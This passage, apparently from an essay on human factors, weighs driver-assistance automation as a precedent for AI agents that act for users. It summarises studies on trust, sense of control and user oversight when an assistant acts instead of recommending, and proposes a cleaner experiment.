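There are almost no direct tests with AI. The closest is *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026), an experiment led from the University of Patras in Greece. In it, 72 adults did three short tasks in a mock online shop with a chat assistant, and each of them used the assistant in two modes. In one mode, it recommended a product, a coupon or a delivery option and the person did the clicking. In the other, it carried out these steps and the person could undo them. About half of the participants saw only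 short statements from the assistant, and the rest also saw a preview of each action and a brief reason for it.

The table shows the change when the assistant acted instead of recommending. For trust and control, the last column adds up the study's estimates.

| Outcome | Short statements only | With a preview and a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (scale of 1 to 5) | 0.3 lower | 0.6 higher |
| Sense of control (1 to 5) | 0.6 lower | 0.1 higher |
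| Unease (1 to 5) | 0.8 higher | No clear difference from the other group |
| Time per task | 26 seconds shorter | No clear difference from the other group |
| Odds of reversing the assistant's choice | 3 times as high | No clear difference from the other group |

Acting lowered trust in the assistant only when it gave no preview or reason. This supports Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai's explanation for the steering block, that people accept an automatic action as long as it does not surprise them. But the preview did not remove the extra unease, so people may trust an assistant's choices and still dislike having it act for them. A single trust score would not show this, and the same can happen with AEB.

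The extra reversals are weaker evidence of distrust than they seem. A shopper who dislikes a recommendation can click on something else, but has to reverse the choice if the assistant has already put the item in the cart.

The results need repeating before anyone relies on them. The study reports an average of 5.18 for how transparent the assistant seemed, on a scale that ends at 5, so either the data or the reporting contains a mistake. The tasks also lasted only a few minutes, and participants could reverse every action and paid no real money.

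*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment on a related question. In a simulated environment, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, including credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the experiment varied how much the user took part in each stage. The agent acted in every version, so the experiment compares degrees of supervision rather than advice with action.

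Taking part helped users repair poor plans and fix errors in execution, but it did not help them judge when to trust the agent, possibly because wrong plans still looked plausible. Taking part also required more mental effort and made users less confident in their decisions. Giving people a way to intervene therefore does not ensure that they will use it well. The same was true of the Ingolstadt drivers, who could cancel needless braking by pressing the accelerator.

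### How much weight the precedent can bear

The best argument for using driver assistance as a precedent for AI is that it concerns ordinary people. Much of the older research on automation studied pilots and plant operators, who have training and procedures. Most people who use AI have neither, and drivers mostly have neither for their assistance systems. Some constraints also apply whatever the technology. If real threats are rare, most alerts will be needless, and advice prevents harm only if someone follows it.

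However, the evidence from driving does not establish that acting by itself changes how people regard a machine, and the whole argument depends on that claim. Taking the driving precedent at face value could also mislead designers. Nearly all drivers leave front crash prevention on, but that system almost never acts, and it does so for a purpose they share. Their choice is very little evidence of whether people would readily accept an AI agent that sends emails all afternoon.

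The argument therefore fails as a general prediction. It works better for AI that resembles AEB, such as security software that disconnects a computer as soon as a malicious program starts encrypting its files. That software acts rarely and briefly, for a purpose its user shares, and the user sees the effect immediately. Lane centering is a closer precedent for agents that work through long tasks, but the evidence on how drivers respond to it is mixed.

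An experiment with AI could test the missing step more cleanly than any study of cars has. Researchers could give two groups the same agent and the same requests, and change only whether it recommends each action or carries it out. Both versions would make the same errors, send the same number of messages and start with the same settings. After several weeks of use with real consequences, the researchers would compare how often people checked the agent's work, how many errors they caught and whether they kept using it. Any difference between the groups would come from whether the agent acted, without the other possible causes that complicate comparisons between warning systems and automatic braking.
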